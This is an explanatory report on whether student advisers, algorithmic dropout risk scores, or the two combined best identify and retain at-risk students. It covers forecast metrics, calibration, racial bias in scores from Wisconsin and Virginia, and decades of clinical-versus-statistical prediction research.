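# Advisers and Risk Scores in Student Retention: Does Combining Them Beat Either Alone?

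## What is compared and what counts as better

Many students leave college or high school without finishing. In the United States, roughly one in three undergraduates who start a bachelor's degree will not complete it within six years, according to The EDU Ledger's *When AI Flags a Student in Trouble* (2026). To identify such students sooner, institutions have bought or built early warning systems, which are software that computes a risk score for each student and shows it to an adviser. A risk score estimates, from recorded data, how likely a student is to drop out or fail. An adviser is anyone who supports students individually, whether an academic adviser, a counsellor, a tutor or, in schools, a teacher in that role.

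American high schools adopted these systems first. In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) trace their rapid spread to two 2007 pilot studies, in Chicago and Philadelphia, which showed that attendance, behaviour and course results could identify likely dropouts. By the 2014–15 school year, 52% of respondents to a federal survey had some version of one, and universities have since followed. Advisers know things about their students that no database holds, so an adviser and a score together might do better than either alone. Whether they do depends heavily on what is compared and what counts as better.

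### From student records to outreach

Usually, a model calculates a risk score from records the institution already keeps, which are grades, attendance, financial aid and log-ins to the learning platform. When the score passes a threshold, the software flags the student to an adviser. The adviser decides whether to contact the student and what to offer, and the student then stays or leaves.

Georgia State University, the standard example in higher education, generates more than 100,000 alerts a year. Timothy Renick, who runs the university's National Institute for Student Success, told The EDU Ledger that each alert goes first to the student's assigned adviser, who may call, arrange a meeting, text or just send a routine email. An adviser at a large public university may have 400 or more students, so someone has to decide whom to call first, whether or not there is a risk score.

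Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System does the same job for schools. It uses more than 40 features to estimate the probability that a public-school pupil in grades 5 to 8 will graduate on time, so a low score means high risk. According to Perdomo and colleagues, the software adds a margin of about 0.03 to the score and labels a pupil high-risk if the total is still below 0.785. About 11% of pupils get this label. The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023) reported that schools receive a list with green, yellow or red beside each name. High-school counsellors use the predictions mainly to sort new ninth-graders, and the state recommends, but does not require, that they start with the high-risk group.

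State officials chose the 0.785 threshold to balance the number of pupils in each category; the data did not require that value. In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) write that such thresholds commonly come from the budget for help or from weighing the consequences of missing someone against those of a false alarm. A flag therefore depends on the institution's capacity as well as the student's risk.

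### The adviser, the score and the joint decision

An adviser working without a risk score has still seen the grades, and she may follow an office rule such as calling everyone on academic probation. Liu and colleagues borrow the term "bureaucratic counterfactual" for what an organisation would do without a model, usually a mix of manual rules and discretion. The adviser also has private information, meaning things she knows about a student that are not in the model's data. Soland's *Kappan* article *Is "Moneyball" the Next Big Thing in Education?* (2014) lists attitudes, behaviour and aspirations, which teachers observe every day and most early warning systems omit.

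"Score alone" means that nobody reviews the case. In a forecasting study, students are ranked by score and the list is cut off at the number of places available. In practice, the score triggers an automatic message to the student. Some vendors now sell this kind of system. EAB, whose software Georgia State first used, markets an assistant that it says "launches the right next step autonomously".

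The joint decision is the decision an adviser makes after seeing the score, even if the adviser follows the score without question or disregards it. Following a wrong score and overriding a right one both count against the joint decision.

### One cohort, three lists

Advisers, risk scores, and the two combined can be compared on how well each identifies the students who will leave, and on how many students stay who would otherwise have left.

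Forecasts can be compared using an invented cohort of 1,000 students, of whom 200 will leave without extra support. The college can offer outreach to 150. The 150 students with the highest risk scores include 90 leavers. The list's precision, the share of flagged students who would leave, is 90 out of 150, or 60%. Its recall, the share of all leavers whom it flags, is 90 out of 200, or 45%. An adviser's own list of 150 includes 70 leavers, which gives a precision of 47% and a recall of 35%. A random list of 150 would include about 30. Even a perfect list could include only 150 of the 200 leavers, so low recall may be due to the limit on outreach rather than poor forecasting.

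Precision and recall describe the ranking at one cutoff, while the AUC describes the whole ranking. It is the probability that a randomly chosen leaver has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen stayer, with 0.5 for pure chance and 1 for a perfect order. The cohort contains 200 × 800 = 160,000 such pairs. With an AUC of 0.80, which Perdomo and colleagues found for Wisconsin's eighth-grade scores, 128,000 of them would be in the right order. The AUC is useful for comparing models but is a surprisingly poor guide to how many of the 150 places go to leavers. If 90 of the top 150 students are leavers, the AUC could be anywhere from about 0.42 to 0.96, depending on how the students rank within the top 150 and within the other 850.

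Calibration means that predicted rates match actual rates, so 30% of students scored at 30% risk leave. A score can rank students well without being calibrated. If every score in a calibrated model were halved, the ranking, the top 150 and the AUC would not change, but 60% of the students scored at 30% would leave. Similarly, Wisconsin's scores consistently understate the chance of graduating, but pupils with higher scores do graduate more often.

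Such an error is mostly harmless when a college fills 150 places from the top of a list, but it matters when someone relies on the value of a score and not just its rank. *A Unified Survival Benchmark for Temporal Dropout Risk Prediction in Learning Analytics* (2026) proposes that a university score all active enrolments at the end of week four and flag everyone above a 0.30 probability of dropout for tutor contact. Tutors would begin with the flagged students who have been least active online. If the model were uncalibrated, the 0.30 threshold would be an arbitrary point on a ranking. An adviser also needs a calibrated score if she wants to weigh it against what a student told her last week.

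Calibration errors that differ between groups also distort the ranking. Among Wisconsin pupils whose actual graduation rate was 80%, White pupils had scores of about 0.35 and non-White pupils had scores closer to 0.6. A school that worked through a single list, starting with the lowest scores, would reach the White pupils first, although both groups were equally at risk.

### Why a good forecast may change nothing

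A list of likely leavers improves retention only if it changes what someone does and that action works. Suppose that a call from an adviser persuades one in ten of the leavers it reaches to stay. Calling the students on the score's list would then retain 9, compared with 7 for the adviser's list and 15 for a perfect list. If the calls persuade nobody, even a perfect list makes no difference. The score also adds nothing for a student the adviser was going to call anyway.

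The students most likely to leave may also be the hardest to keep. Liu and colleagues express this in the notation of causal inference, where Y(1) is a student's outcome with help and Y(0) is the outcome without it. A risk score ranks students by the expected value of Y(0), given their records. A college that wants to retain as many students as possible should rank them by the expected difference, Y(1) − Y(0). The two rankings can differ considerably. If the adviser's 70 leavers include many with a problem she can fix, such as an unpaid bill, her calls might keep one in five of them, or 14 students, compared with 9 from the score's list, even though her forecast was less accurate.

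Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, found such a mismatch among New York community-college students, where sending financial aid reminders to those least likely to renew their aid was a very poor policy. Fairness can still be a reason to put the neediest first. Liu and colleagues accept that, and ask institutions to make the choice openly.

Researchers who build predictive models acknowledge that forecasting outcomes is different from improving them. *When Administrative Networks Fail* (2025), a forecasting study of engineering students, cautions that even a highly accurate model is not in itself an effective intervention strategy. *Stabilising Learner Trajectories* (2025) cites reviews that find the models are good enough for triage, but that their impact depends on how staff use the scores in their routines and decisions. In Wisconsin, the model ranked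 students accurately, but Perdomo and colleagues could not rule out that the high-risk label had no effect on graduation.

Successful outreach also makes forecasts harder to evaluate. Soland writes that early warning systems "are meant to thwart the very predictions they make". Suppose a list of 150 students includes 100 who would have left without outreach, and outreach keeps 20 of them. Only 80 leave, so a researcher who counts departures at the end of the year will calculate a precision of 53%, when the true figure was 67%. A similar distortion affects the models, because past students who stayed with advisers' help appear in the training data simply as students who stayed. A model fitted to those records may rate similar students as safe, and those ratings may be wrong if the help stops.

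A clean test of forecasting needs predictions that nobody acts on, or an adjustment for any help that followed. Testing whether help changes outcomes requires a comparison group, preferably a randomly assigned one. Randomized trials usually estimate the intention-to-treat effect, which is the difference in outcomes between the groups as assigned, whether or not each student received the help.

### Beating the adviser and beating both

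Suppose the adviser sees the scores before she draws up her list, and the joint list contains 80 leavers. She has improved on her own 70, and a college that compared her results with and without the software would be pleased. But the college would have reached ten more leavers by using the score's top 150 unchanged. The joint list shows complementarity only if it contains more than 90 leavers.

Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) define complementarity formally in *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*. If L is the error over a set of cases, complementarity holds when L(joint) is smaller than both L(adviser) and L(score). This standard comes from research outside education, and *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) is an early statement of it. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) review experiments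 in many other fields. They call meeting this standard "synergy" and use "augmentation" for the weaker result of beating the person alone.

Many studies test only augmentation, meaning whether people do better with AI than without it. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that this makes sense where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, and a college that would never let software contact students unsupervised can give the same reason. But unless the college also compares the combination with the risk score alone, it cannot tell whether its advisers' changes to the list are helping.

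The combined list beats the score's list only if the adviser adds more leavers than she removes. Suppose she replaces 30 of the 150 students on the score's list. The list's precision is 60%, so if she removes names at random, she will lose about 18 leavers, and her 30 additions must include more than 18 to improve on the score's list. If she can tell which flagged students are in no real danger of leaving, she might remove only 10 leavers, add 20, and finish with 100 leavers instead of 90.

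Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, classify decisions by whether the person, the algorithm and the final choice were each right, and apply the scheme to clinical cases. Complementarity requires the joint decision to beat both the person and the algorithm. If the final choice follows the two whenever they agree, their definitions imply that it beats the algorithm only if the person overrules the algorithm rightly more often than wrongly, and beats the person only if the algorithm changes her mind for the better more often than for the worse.

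This standard is demanding but in some ways crude. Ferrario and colleagues point out that it is relative, so a poor adviser and a poor score can meet it together. In the invented cohort, a joint list with 36 leavers would qualify if the separate lists had 32 and 34, although 114 of its 150 places would go to students who were staying anyway. The definition also doesn't account for the size of the gain or the resources it takes. A joint list with 91 leavers passes if the better separate list has 90, even if the extra one took a week of an adviser's time and could easily be luck. Nobody can observe complementarity while the decisions are being made, because it depends on later outcomes.

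Under the second yardstick, a ranked list has no effect until someone or something acts on it, so a test of the score alone has to include an automatic action, usually a message. A trial that compares these messages with advisers' phone calls compares two kinds of help as well as two ways of choosing students. To isolate the effect of how students are chosen, researchers would have to give the same help to the students on every list.

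| Comparison | Forecasting who will leave | Changing who leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Joint against adviser | Does the joint list contain more than the adviser's 70 leavers? | Do more students stay when advisers see the scores than when they do not? |
| Joint against score | Does the joint list contain more than the score's 90 leavers? | Do more students stay when an adviser reviews the scores than when the software acts on them directly? |
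| Adviser against score | Does the adviser's own list contain more leavers than the score's? | Do more students stay when advisers choose and act without scores than when the software acts alone? |

A test of complementarity has to fill the first two rows of a column, but most studies fill only one cell, and a paper that reports only a model's accuracy fills none. The federal trial that Perdomo and colleagues describe, which randomly assigned an early warning system to about half of 73 Midwestern schools, belongs in the top right-hand cell. In 2014, Soland knew of no work in education that combined the two kinds of forecast. Other fields show the same imbalance. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, gathered 1,955 comparisons between people working with generative AI and people working alone, and only 171 of them also measured the AI alone.

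## What a retention risk score can and cannot predict

Developers and administrators decide most of what a risk score means long before an adviser sees it. They choose an outcome to predict, gather records from before that outcome, fit a model to past students whose outcomes they know, and apply it to current students.

### How a score is made

Dropout has no standard definition. *Temporal and Between-Group Variability in College Dropout Prediction* (Glandorf, Lee and colleagues, 2024) counted students at the University of California, Irvine, as dropouts if they had no degree and took no courses for four consecutive terms. *Predicting Student Dropout in Higher Education* (Aulck, Velagapudi and colleagues, 2016) counted everyone at the University of Washington without a degree after six years. *Bringing Transparency to Predictive Analytics* (Bird, Castleman and colleagues, 2021) predicted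 whether Virginia community-college students would earn any college-level credential within six years, which 34% did. The Virginia data include degrees from other institutions, so a student who transfers and graduates elsewhere counts as a success there but as a dropout in the Irvine and Washington data, even if her adviser helped her transfer.

The inputs also vary from model to model. Irvine's model used 39 predictors, including family background, school grades and test scores, and then college grades, courses passed and terms enrolled. Virginia's models also drew on financial aid and enrolment at other colleges, and school systems such as Wisconsin's add attendance. Glandorf and colleagues left out learning-platform activity because courses use the platforms so differently, and they left out surveys because too few students answer them.

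A model is trained on students whose outcomes are already known, so predicting a six-year outcome requires data on people who enrolled at least six years ago. Todd Feathers reported in The Markup that EAB trains its Navigate software on from two to more than ten years of each client's own student outcomes. Past students have complete records, while many current students have been enrolled for only a term or two. When the Virginia researchers cut the old records short to resemble those of current students, the AUC of a simple regression rose from 0.76 to 0.81. Adding more detailed predictors raised it to 0.88.

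Setting the threshold for flagging students is usually the last step. The threshold depends on how many students the college can help, so hiring another adviser lowers it. A lower threshold catches more of the students who would leave, but it also flags more who would have stayed.

### Measured accuracy

Models for schools predict further ahead. *Machine Learning Predicts Upper Secondary Education Dropout* (Psyridou, Prezja and colleagues, 2024) used Finnish data that began in kindergarten, including tests of reading, arithmetic and motivation, to predict which pupils would fail to finish upper secondary school on time.

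| Model | Students | Data available up to | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland (Psyridou and colleagues) | About 2,000 kindergarten children, plus later classmates | Grade 6 | 0.61 |
| | | Grade 9 | 0.65 |
| Washington (Aulck and colleagues) | 32,538 | End of first term | 0.73 |
| Irvine (Glandorf and colleagues) | 33,133 | End of first term | 0.76 |
| | | End of first year | 0.83 |
| | | End of second year | 0.91 |
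| Virginia (Bird and colleagues) | 331,254 | Various points, to match current students | 0.88–0.90 |

The models' outcomes and students differ too much for a strict ranking. Virginia's model scores people at every stage of college, which probably raises its AUC, because it is fairly easy to place someone one course short of a degree above someone in her first term.

A model's precision, the share of its warnings that prove correct, depends on how common the outcome is. Bird, Castleman and Song (2023), in *Are Algorithms Biased in Education?*, built two further Virginia models, one for completing a degree and one for passing a course with at least a C. Among students predicted not to finish a degree, 87% of White students and 90% of Black students did not finish. Choosing students at random would have been right for 61% and 78%, because most students at these colleges never finish. Failing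 or withdrawing from a course is less common, and the course model's precision was 49% for White students and 56% for Black students, so about half of its warnings were false alarms.

The Finnish model with data up to grade 9 flagged 60% of the pupils who later dropped out, but it also flagged about 38% of those who finished on time. The published precision of 0.58 appears to be an average of the model's precision for dropouts and its precision for graduates. The paper's other figures imply that about a quarter of the pupils dropped out. If so, only about 35% of the flagged pupils dropped out.

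Accuracy, the share of all predictions that are right, can make a model look better than it is. At Irvine, predicting after the first year that no student would leave would have been correct for 86.9% of students. The best model was correct for 90.2%, or 98 mistakes per 1,000 students instead of 131.

### What a college gains and loses by waiting

At entry, Irvine's model had little data beyond school results and background. It ranked students better than chance, but it was no more accurate than assuming everyone would stay. College grades became the strongest predictor after one term, and the AUC then rose from 0.76 to 0.83 by the end of the first year.

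The further rise to 0.91 is less useful than it looks. By the end of the second year, the most important predictor by far was the number of terms a student had enrolled in. The data still included students who had missed a few terms but not yet four in a row, so the model was probably flagging some who had already stopped coming. An adviser would have to persuade those students to return, whereas a year earlier she might have been able to keep them from leaving.

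Washington's non-completers enrolled for an average of 7.35 quarters, or about two and a half academic years, before leaving. A score calculated after the first quarter therefore leaves an adviser roughly six more quarters to act, on average. Waiting two academic years leaves little more than one quarter, and many of the students have gone by then. Aulck and colleagues also tried to predict when each non-completer would leave, but their typical error was about five quarters, little better than guessing the average for everyone. A high score therefore gives an adviser a reason to call a student but little idea of how soon the student might leave.

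In Finland, three more years of data raised the AUC by only 0.04. A school that used the grade 6 model could act three years earlier, but about two in three of its flags would be wrong. Psyridou and colleagues want more data and independent validation before anyone uses the models in practice.

The earliest forecasts come before a student enrols. Nielsen, Raaschou-Pedersen and colleagues (2025), in *Trading off performance and human oversight in algorithmic policy*, predicted degree completion from Danish admissions data. Their advanced sequential models outperformed simpler models and were more accurate and fairer than current practice, which relies on school grades or human judgment. But they were less transparent and allowed less human oversight.

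Nielsen and colleagues proposed using their models in admissions, particularly under a national policy that cuts places by 10%. An applicant could then lose a place because of an error nobody can trace. They estimate that even simple models could bring significant economic benefits, so a cautious government would not have to choose the least transparent option. Giving up transparency for accuracy is easier to accept when a score only prompts an offer of help.

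### Similar accuracy, different students

Elsewhere, complex methods have added little. At Irvine, the best method's AUC after one year was only 0.01 higher than that of logistic regression, a standard statistical method. Another year of data raised the AUC by 0.08. In Virginia, the AUC ranged from 0.88 for linear regression to 0.90 for XGBoost, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees. Education Next's *Big Data on Campus* (2021), written by the Virginia researchers, applies these results to a college of 33,000 students, where linear regression would predict 27,119 outcomes correctly and XGBoost 681 more.

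But the methods did not flag the same students. XGBoost flagged only 60% of the students whom linear regression rated high-risk. At that rate, a college with room to help 150 students could switch from one method to the other and replace 60 of the names on its list, with hardly any change in overall accuracy. Linear and logistic regression agreed on 86% of the riskiest tenth of students, while a random forest and a recurrent neural network agreed on half. Agreement was lower for students at more moderate risk, whom some colleges prefer to target because they may respond better to help.

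This can happen because many students have nearly the same estimated risk, so a small difference between models can move them across the cutoff. The two lists may contain about the same number of students who go on to leave. An adviser who sees only one list cannot tell which students any sensible model would flag and which are on it because of the vendor's choice of method.

One remedy is to build many defensible versions of a model and check which results hold across them. *Understanding Predictive Models of Student Success with a Multiverse Analysis* (2025) does this for first-year retention, examining fit and fairness. Kung and Yu (2020), in *Interpretable Models Do Not Compromise Accuracy or Fairness in Predicting College Success*, found that simpler models were no more biased than complicated ones and recommended using the simpler models with human evaluation.

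### Missing records and changing cohorts

Colleges most want to reach new students early, but they have the least data on them. The 2023 Virginia models filled a first-term student's academic history with zeros and added a marker to show that it was missing. At Washington, SAT scores were available for 40% of students and ACT scores for 12%, so the researchers estimated the missing scores from students' other characteristics. A student's actual score may be quite different from an estimate based on similar students. A risk score built from term grades also stays the same between grade reports, whatever happens to the student in the meantime.

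Some reasons students leave never enter the data. Aulck and colleagues had no information about students' finances, although they thought money was a major reason students leave. Glandorf and colleagues note that administrative records contain little about social integration. A bereavement or a lost job may show up only as a bad grade months later, though an adviser could have heard about it the same week.

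Students also change from one cohort to the next. At Washington, attrition fell from 27.6% in the 1998 entering class to 20.2% in the 2006 class. A model calibrated to the first class would predict about 74 too many departures per 1,000 students in the second, so a fixed threshold would flag too many people. Aulck and colleagues tested their model on a random sample from the cohorts used to train it, so its AUC of 0.73 does not measure how well it would perform on later cohorts. The 2023 Virginia study used a stricter test, training on earlier cohorts and predicting later ones.

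### Errors that differ by race

Both 2023 Virginia models understated Black students' risk relative to White students'. Among students in the bottom 30% of course-completion scores, 47% of Black students passed, compared with 54% of White students. The corresponding degree-completion rates were 3.4% and 4.1%. As in Wisconsin, a college working through a single list would pass over some non-White students while helping White students at lower risk.

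To measure the effect on outreach, Bird and colleagues simulated an unbiased list by replacing the least risky White students on it with the next-riskiest Black students until both groups had the same actual success rate. If a college targeted the bottom tenth of course-completion scores, the unbiased list would include 23% more Black students and 14% fewer White students. In the working paper, the degree model's bias was nearly four times as large in the bottom tenth as in the bottom half. In the journal version, Bird, Castleman and Song (2025) put that ratio at more than five and found the reverse pattern for course completion. The working paper also reported more than twice as much bias for first-term students as for returning ones, which suggests that short records are part of the cause.

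Gándara, Anahideh and colleagues (2024) seem to have found the opposite in *Inside the Black Box*. They predicted which students in a nationally representative sample would earn a bachelor's degree, and they included race among the inputs.

| Group | Graduates whom the model expected to fail | Non-graduates whom the model expected to succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 6% | 73% |
| White | 12% | 65% |
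| Black | 19% | 33% |
| Hispanic | 21% | 28% |

The models in Gándara and colleagues' study seem to underestimate Black and Hispanic students' chances of success, while the Virginia models in Bird and colleagues' study seem to overestimate Black students' chances. However, these results come from different comparisons. Gándara and colleagues compare the predictions for students who had the same outcome, whereas Bird and colleagues compare the outcomes of students who had similar predictions.

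Even perfectly calibrated scores can produce the gaps in the table when one group has more low-scoring students than another. Suppose that in one group of 100 students, 80 have an 80% chance of graduating and 20 have a 40% chance. In another group of 100, 40 have an 80% chance and 60 have a 40% chance. The model scores every student correctly and predicts success for anyone above 50%. In the first group, 72 students graduate, and the model wrongly predicts failure for 8 of them, or 11%. In the second group, 56 graduate, and it wrongly predicts failure for 24 of them, or 43%. It also wrongly predicts success for 57% of the non-graduates in the first group and 18% in the second.

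So the national figures do not show that an adviser should mentally raise a Black student's chance of graduating. They do show which groups each kind of mistake affects more. If a flag brings help, a false prediction of success does more harm, because a student who will leave gets no call, and that mistake was more common for White and Asian students. If staff use flags to steer students out of demanding majors, a false prediction of failure does more harm, and that mistake was more common for Black and Hispanic students. Gándara and colleagues tried four techniques for reducing these gaps, and none removed them entirely.

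*Texas A&M Drops Race from Student Risk Algorithm Following Markup Investigation* (The Markup, 2021) reported that nearly all the universities examined used race as an input to EAB's Navigate software, several of them as a "high impact predictor". It also reported that the software gave Black students high risk scores at two to four times the rate of White students. Those ratios compare how often each group was labeled high risk, but without the students' later outcomes, they cannot show how many of the labels were wrong. Texas A&M stopped using the scores for advising and asked EAB to remove race from future models, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Race Used as Factor for Student Risk Algorithm*.

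Removing race from a risk model may achieve little. In Virginia it left accuracy virtually unchanged, because other predictors carry much of the same information. Black students' average GPA, for example, was 2.13, against 2.63 for everyone else. The effect on calibration differed between two models that the same team built from the same records. Removing race increased the bias against at-risk Black students in the course model but slightly reduced it in the degree model. A college that removes race on principle could therefore offer less help to the Black students who need it.

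An adviser cannot correct this kind of error case by case, because its size varies with the model, the threshold and how long the student has been in college. But the college can check for it even if the vendor keeps the model secret. Bird and colleagues point out that most of their analysis needs only the raw scores and the students' eventual outcomes.

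## Advisers and teachers against the model as forecasters

A college that distrusts its model's list could ask advisers to name the students in trouble instead. Psychologists have compared human and statistical forecasts of student success since the 1930s, as part of a dispute over "clinical" and "mechanical" prediction. In clinical prediction a person weighs the facts in her head, while in mechanical (or actuarial) prediction a formula combines them the same way every time. Most of the student studies are more than fifty years old, and most tested forecasts of grades.

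### Minnesota's counsellors and a two-variable equation

The psychologist Theodore Sarbin published the best-known comparison in 1943. He followed 162 freshmen, 73 men and 89 women, who entered the arts college of the University of Minnesota in autumn 1939, and used their grades at the end of the first quarter as the outcome. A clerk made the statistical forecast without using any judgement, by entering each student's high-school percentile rank and college aptitude score into a regression equation derived from an earlier group of students.

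Five counsellors from the university's Student Counseling Bureau made the competing forecasts. Each student was rated by one counsellor on an eight-point scale. Four of the counsellors had doctorates, and all had considerable experience with students. Paul Meehl described the study in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, which Pollock excerpts in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. Besides both of the clerk's numbers, the counsellors had notes from a preliminary interview, vocational-interest and personality tests, further aptitude and achievement scores, and an eight-page form completed by the student. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, add that the form covered siblings, hobbies, books in the home and whether the student had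 a quiet place to study. The counsellor also interviewed the student before classes began.

Neither account lists the equation's forecast among these materials, so the counsellors apparently saw the equation's inputs but not its output. Sarbin therefore compared the adviser alone with the score alone.

He measured accuracy by correlation, which is 0 when forecasts are unrelated to results and 1 when they match perfectly. For men, the correlation with actual grades was 0.45 for the equation's forecasts and 0.35 for the counsellors'. For women, it was 0.70 and 0.69. If forecasts and grades both follow a bell curve, the equation would rank two randomly chosen men correctly by grades about 65% of the time, and the counsellors would do so about 61% of the time. For women, both would be right about three times in four.

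It is unclear whether the gap for men is more than chance. Meehl wrote in 1954 that the two methods did not differ significantly, but Grove and Meehl later called the men's difference significant. With only 73 men, the usual test gives a significant difference only if the counsellors' forecasts and the equation's correlated at about 0.9 or higher. Either way, the interview and extra tests gave the counsellors no measurable advantage over an equation that used two numbers from each student's file.

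### Meehl's argument and its weak points

Sarbin's study was one of 16 to 20 comparisons in Meehl's book, depending on how strictly one counts. In all but one, the actuarial forecasts were about as good as the clinician's or better. Grove and Meehl later reclassified the exception as a tie because of a statistical error. They also argued that a tie should count in the equation's favour, since an equation usually costs less. That argument is weaker in advising than in, say, parole decisions, because a college may want its advisers to interview students anyway as part of helping them.

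Meehl was fairly cautious in 1954. He thought Sarbin had generalised too strongly, and he noted that nearly all the studies predicted success in training or schooling, reoffending, or recovery from psychosis. According to Pollock's extracts, he also complained that researchers said too little about the clinicians' skill and that only five studies reported results for individual clinicians. Without those results, nobody could tell whether any of them consistently did better than the equation.

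The small number of counsellors in Sarbin's study makes this a serious objection. They made forecasts for an average of about 32 students each, and one excellent counsellor could easily go unnoticed among four mediocre ones. Pooling the forecasts may also have understated the counsellors' skill. If one habitually gave high ratings and another low ones, the combined correlation would be lower even if both ranked their own students well.

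Two other studies in Meehl's review report results for individual forecasters. In one, at Harvard in 1936, three members of the freshman dean's office independently forecast the first-year grades of 100 randomly chosen students. They had the equation's two inputs, school rank and College Board scores, as well as letters of recommendation, a list of activities and the student's own statement. The correlations between forecast and actual grades were in the 0.60s for all three people and for the equation. One person did better than the equation, which came second, but the margin was too small to rule out luck.

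Melton's study was larger, with 14 counsellors and 543 arts freshmen. The counsellors, graduate students in psychology or educational psychology, made their forecasts right after an interview of 45 minutes to an hour. As a group, they made significantly larger errors than a two-variable equation, and they tended to expect better grades than the students earned. Eleven of the 14 were less accurate than the equation. The other three were more accurate, but not significantly so, and telling whether they were good or just lucky would have required testing them again on later students.

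Using grades as the outcome is also a problem. School rank and aptitude scores measure academic performance, so they should predict academic performance a few months later. Much of the counsellors' extra information concerned family circumstances and interests, which might matter more for whether a student is still enrolled two years later. Grades help to predict dropout, as they did at Irvine, but a forecast of a B average would count as correct in Sarbin's data even if the student earned the B and then left because of an unpaid bill.

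### Nine academic samples, one about persistence

Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues (2013), in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, pooled studies that compared judges with a formula on the same outcome. They excluded comparisons in which the formula used information the judges lacked, but allowed those in which the judges had more. Nine of their samples had academic outcomes.

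| Judges and year of publication | Outcome | Students judged | Formula's correlation | Judges' correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minnesota counsellors, women (1943) | Grades | 89 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Minnesota counsellors, men (1943) | Grades | 73 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Navy interviewers (1947) | Grades | 3,246 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| Counsellors (1964) | Grades | 100 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Psychology graduates (1971) | Grades | 90 | 0.59 | 0.40 |
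| Group judgement (1972) | Grades | 30 | 0.73 | 0.47 |
| Academic staff (1957) | Persistence | 100 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Graduate faculty (1964) | Achievement other than grades | 38 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Admissions committee (1971) | Achievement other than grades | 23 | 0.40 | 0.19 |

The formula had a higher correlation than the judges in all six grade samples. Its average was 0.58, against 0.48 for the judges, after adjusting for formulas that researchers had fitted to the same students they then forecast. A stricter adjustment, which estimates how well the formulas would work on new students, lowers the formula's average only to 0.56. Under the bell-curve assumption, a correlation of 0.58 puts about 70% of pairs of students in the right order and a correlation of 0.48 about 66%, which is a fairly modest difference.

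For outcomes other than grades, the averages were almost equal, at 0.47 and 0.46. This is weak evidence that experts predict as well as formulas when the outcome is broader than grades, because the judges' average comes from 161 students and the near-tie depends on the 38 whom the graduate faculty rated. Without that sample, the judges' average falls to about 0.38, while the formulas' average barely changes.

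Among these studies, only the 1957 one, by Truesdell and Bath, used staying in college as its outcome. Their formula combined achievement scores with parts of interest and personality inventories, and the academic staff had the full inventories. The formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.50 with persistence for 314 students, and the staff's predictions had an average correlation of 0.42 for 100 students. The formula's figure is probably a little high because it is unadjusted, and with so few students the gap could easily be due to chance. The result agrees with the grade studies but is weak evidence by itself.

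### Why experienced judges do no better

Kuncel and colleagues think the main reason is that people are good at gathering information but combine it inconsistently. A counsellor might rely on school rank for one student and on a lively interview for the next. Researchers in several fields have fitted equations to a judge's own past forecasts and found that the equation forecasts better than the judge. The equation applies the judge's usual rule every time, whereas the judge sometimes departs from it, and most of those departures are mistakes.

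Evidence from outside education suggests that experience does little to improve people's forecasts. Grove and Meehl reported on 136 studies of health and human behaviour. The formula did better in 64, the human judge did better in 8, and the two were about equal in the other 64. Neither the judges' experience nor their years of professional training made much difference. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), the full version of that analysis, put the formulas' average advantage at about 10%. The formulas had this advantage even though the judges had more information in most of the studies.

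Dawes (1979) summarised the research more narrowly in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, concluding that standard regression outperforms intuition in predicting a numerical outcome, such as graduate grades, from numerical predictors. If a student tells her adviser that she has lost her job, somebody must record that information before it can become a numerical predictor. Sarbin's counsellors could learn such things in an interview, but it took place before term began, when most of what would go wrong had not happened yet. An adviser who has known a student for a year may forecast better than they did, but none of the grade studies tested that.

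### Teachers and an early warning model

Teachers come closer to that test because they see pupils every day. In 2013, James Soland compared teachers' forecasts with those of an early warning model, using NELS, a national survey of American high-school students, their teachers and their parents that ran from 1988 to 2000. His main finding was that the model forecast which students would go on to college more accurately than the teachers did, and that it remained accurate for students the teachers were unsure or disagreed about (quoted in Bowers and Zhou, 2019, *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Area Under the Curve (AUC)*).

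The result for those uncertain cases is more useful to a school, because a teacher who is unsure about a pupil could reasonably rely on a risk score, and a teacher who is certain has little need for one. The finding doesn't show that the model was right whenever it contradicted a confident teacher.

Soland also modelled dropout, but the comparison that Bowers and Zhou quote concerns college-going. It may not hold for dropout, because statistical predictors vary so much in quality. Bowers and two colleagues had earlier reviewed 110 published dropout flags and found that the vast majority were little better than chance. The best flag based on a single point in time was Chicago's on-track indicator, which combines low course credits with failing a core course in ninth grade. A school that relies on one crude flag has no reason to think that the flag forecasts better than the pupil's teacher.

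Teachers' judgements can also go into the model. Soland (2017), in *Combining Academic, Noncognitive, and College Knowledge Measures to Identify Students*, used data on 9,601 students to predict who would enrol in college and stay for a semester. He used automated methods to reduce thousands of NELS measures to a handful, which included academic preparation, aspirations, socioeconomic status and teachers' perceptions of readiness. The reduced model predicted the outcome correctly for almost 90% of students.

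A model that includes teachers' ratings is therefore likely to beat one that does not. Measuring the gain requires fitting the same model with and without the ratings and comparing the errors. The 90% figure does not measure this gain, and Bowers and Zhou criticise it because overall accuracy does not separate missed students from false alarms.

People's judgments may be more valuable as inputs to a formula than as forecasts. In a study from another field in Meehl's review, skilled readers of interview records rated several specific features of each case, and a crude formula based on their ratings correlated 0.52 with the outcome in a new sample of 47. When the same readers forecast the outcome directly from the same interviews, their predictions had no validity. By analogy, a college might learn more by asking advisers to record whether a student has money trouble or has made friends than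 by asking whether she will leave.

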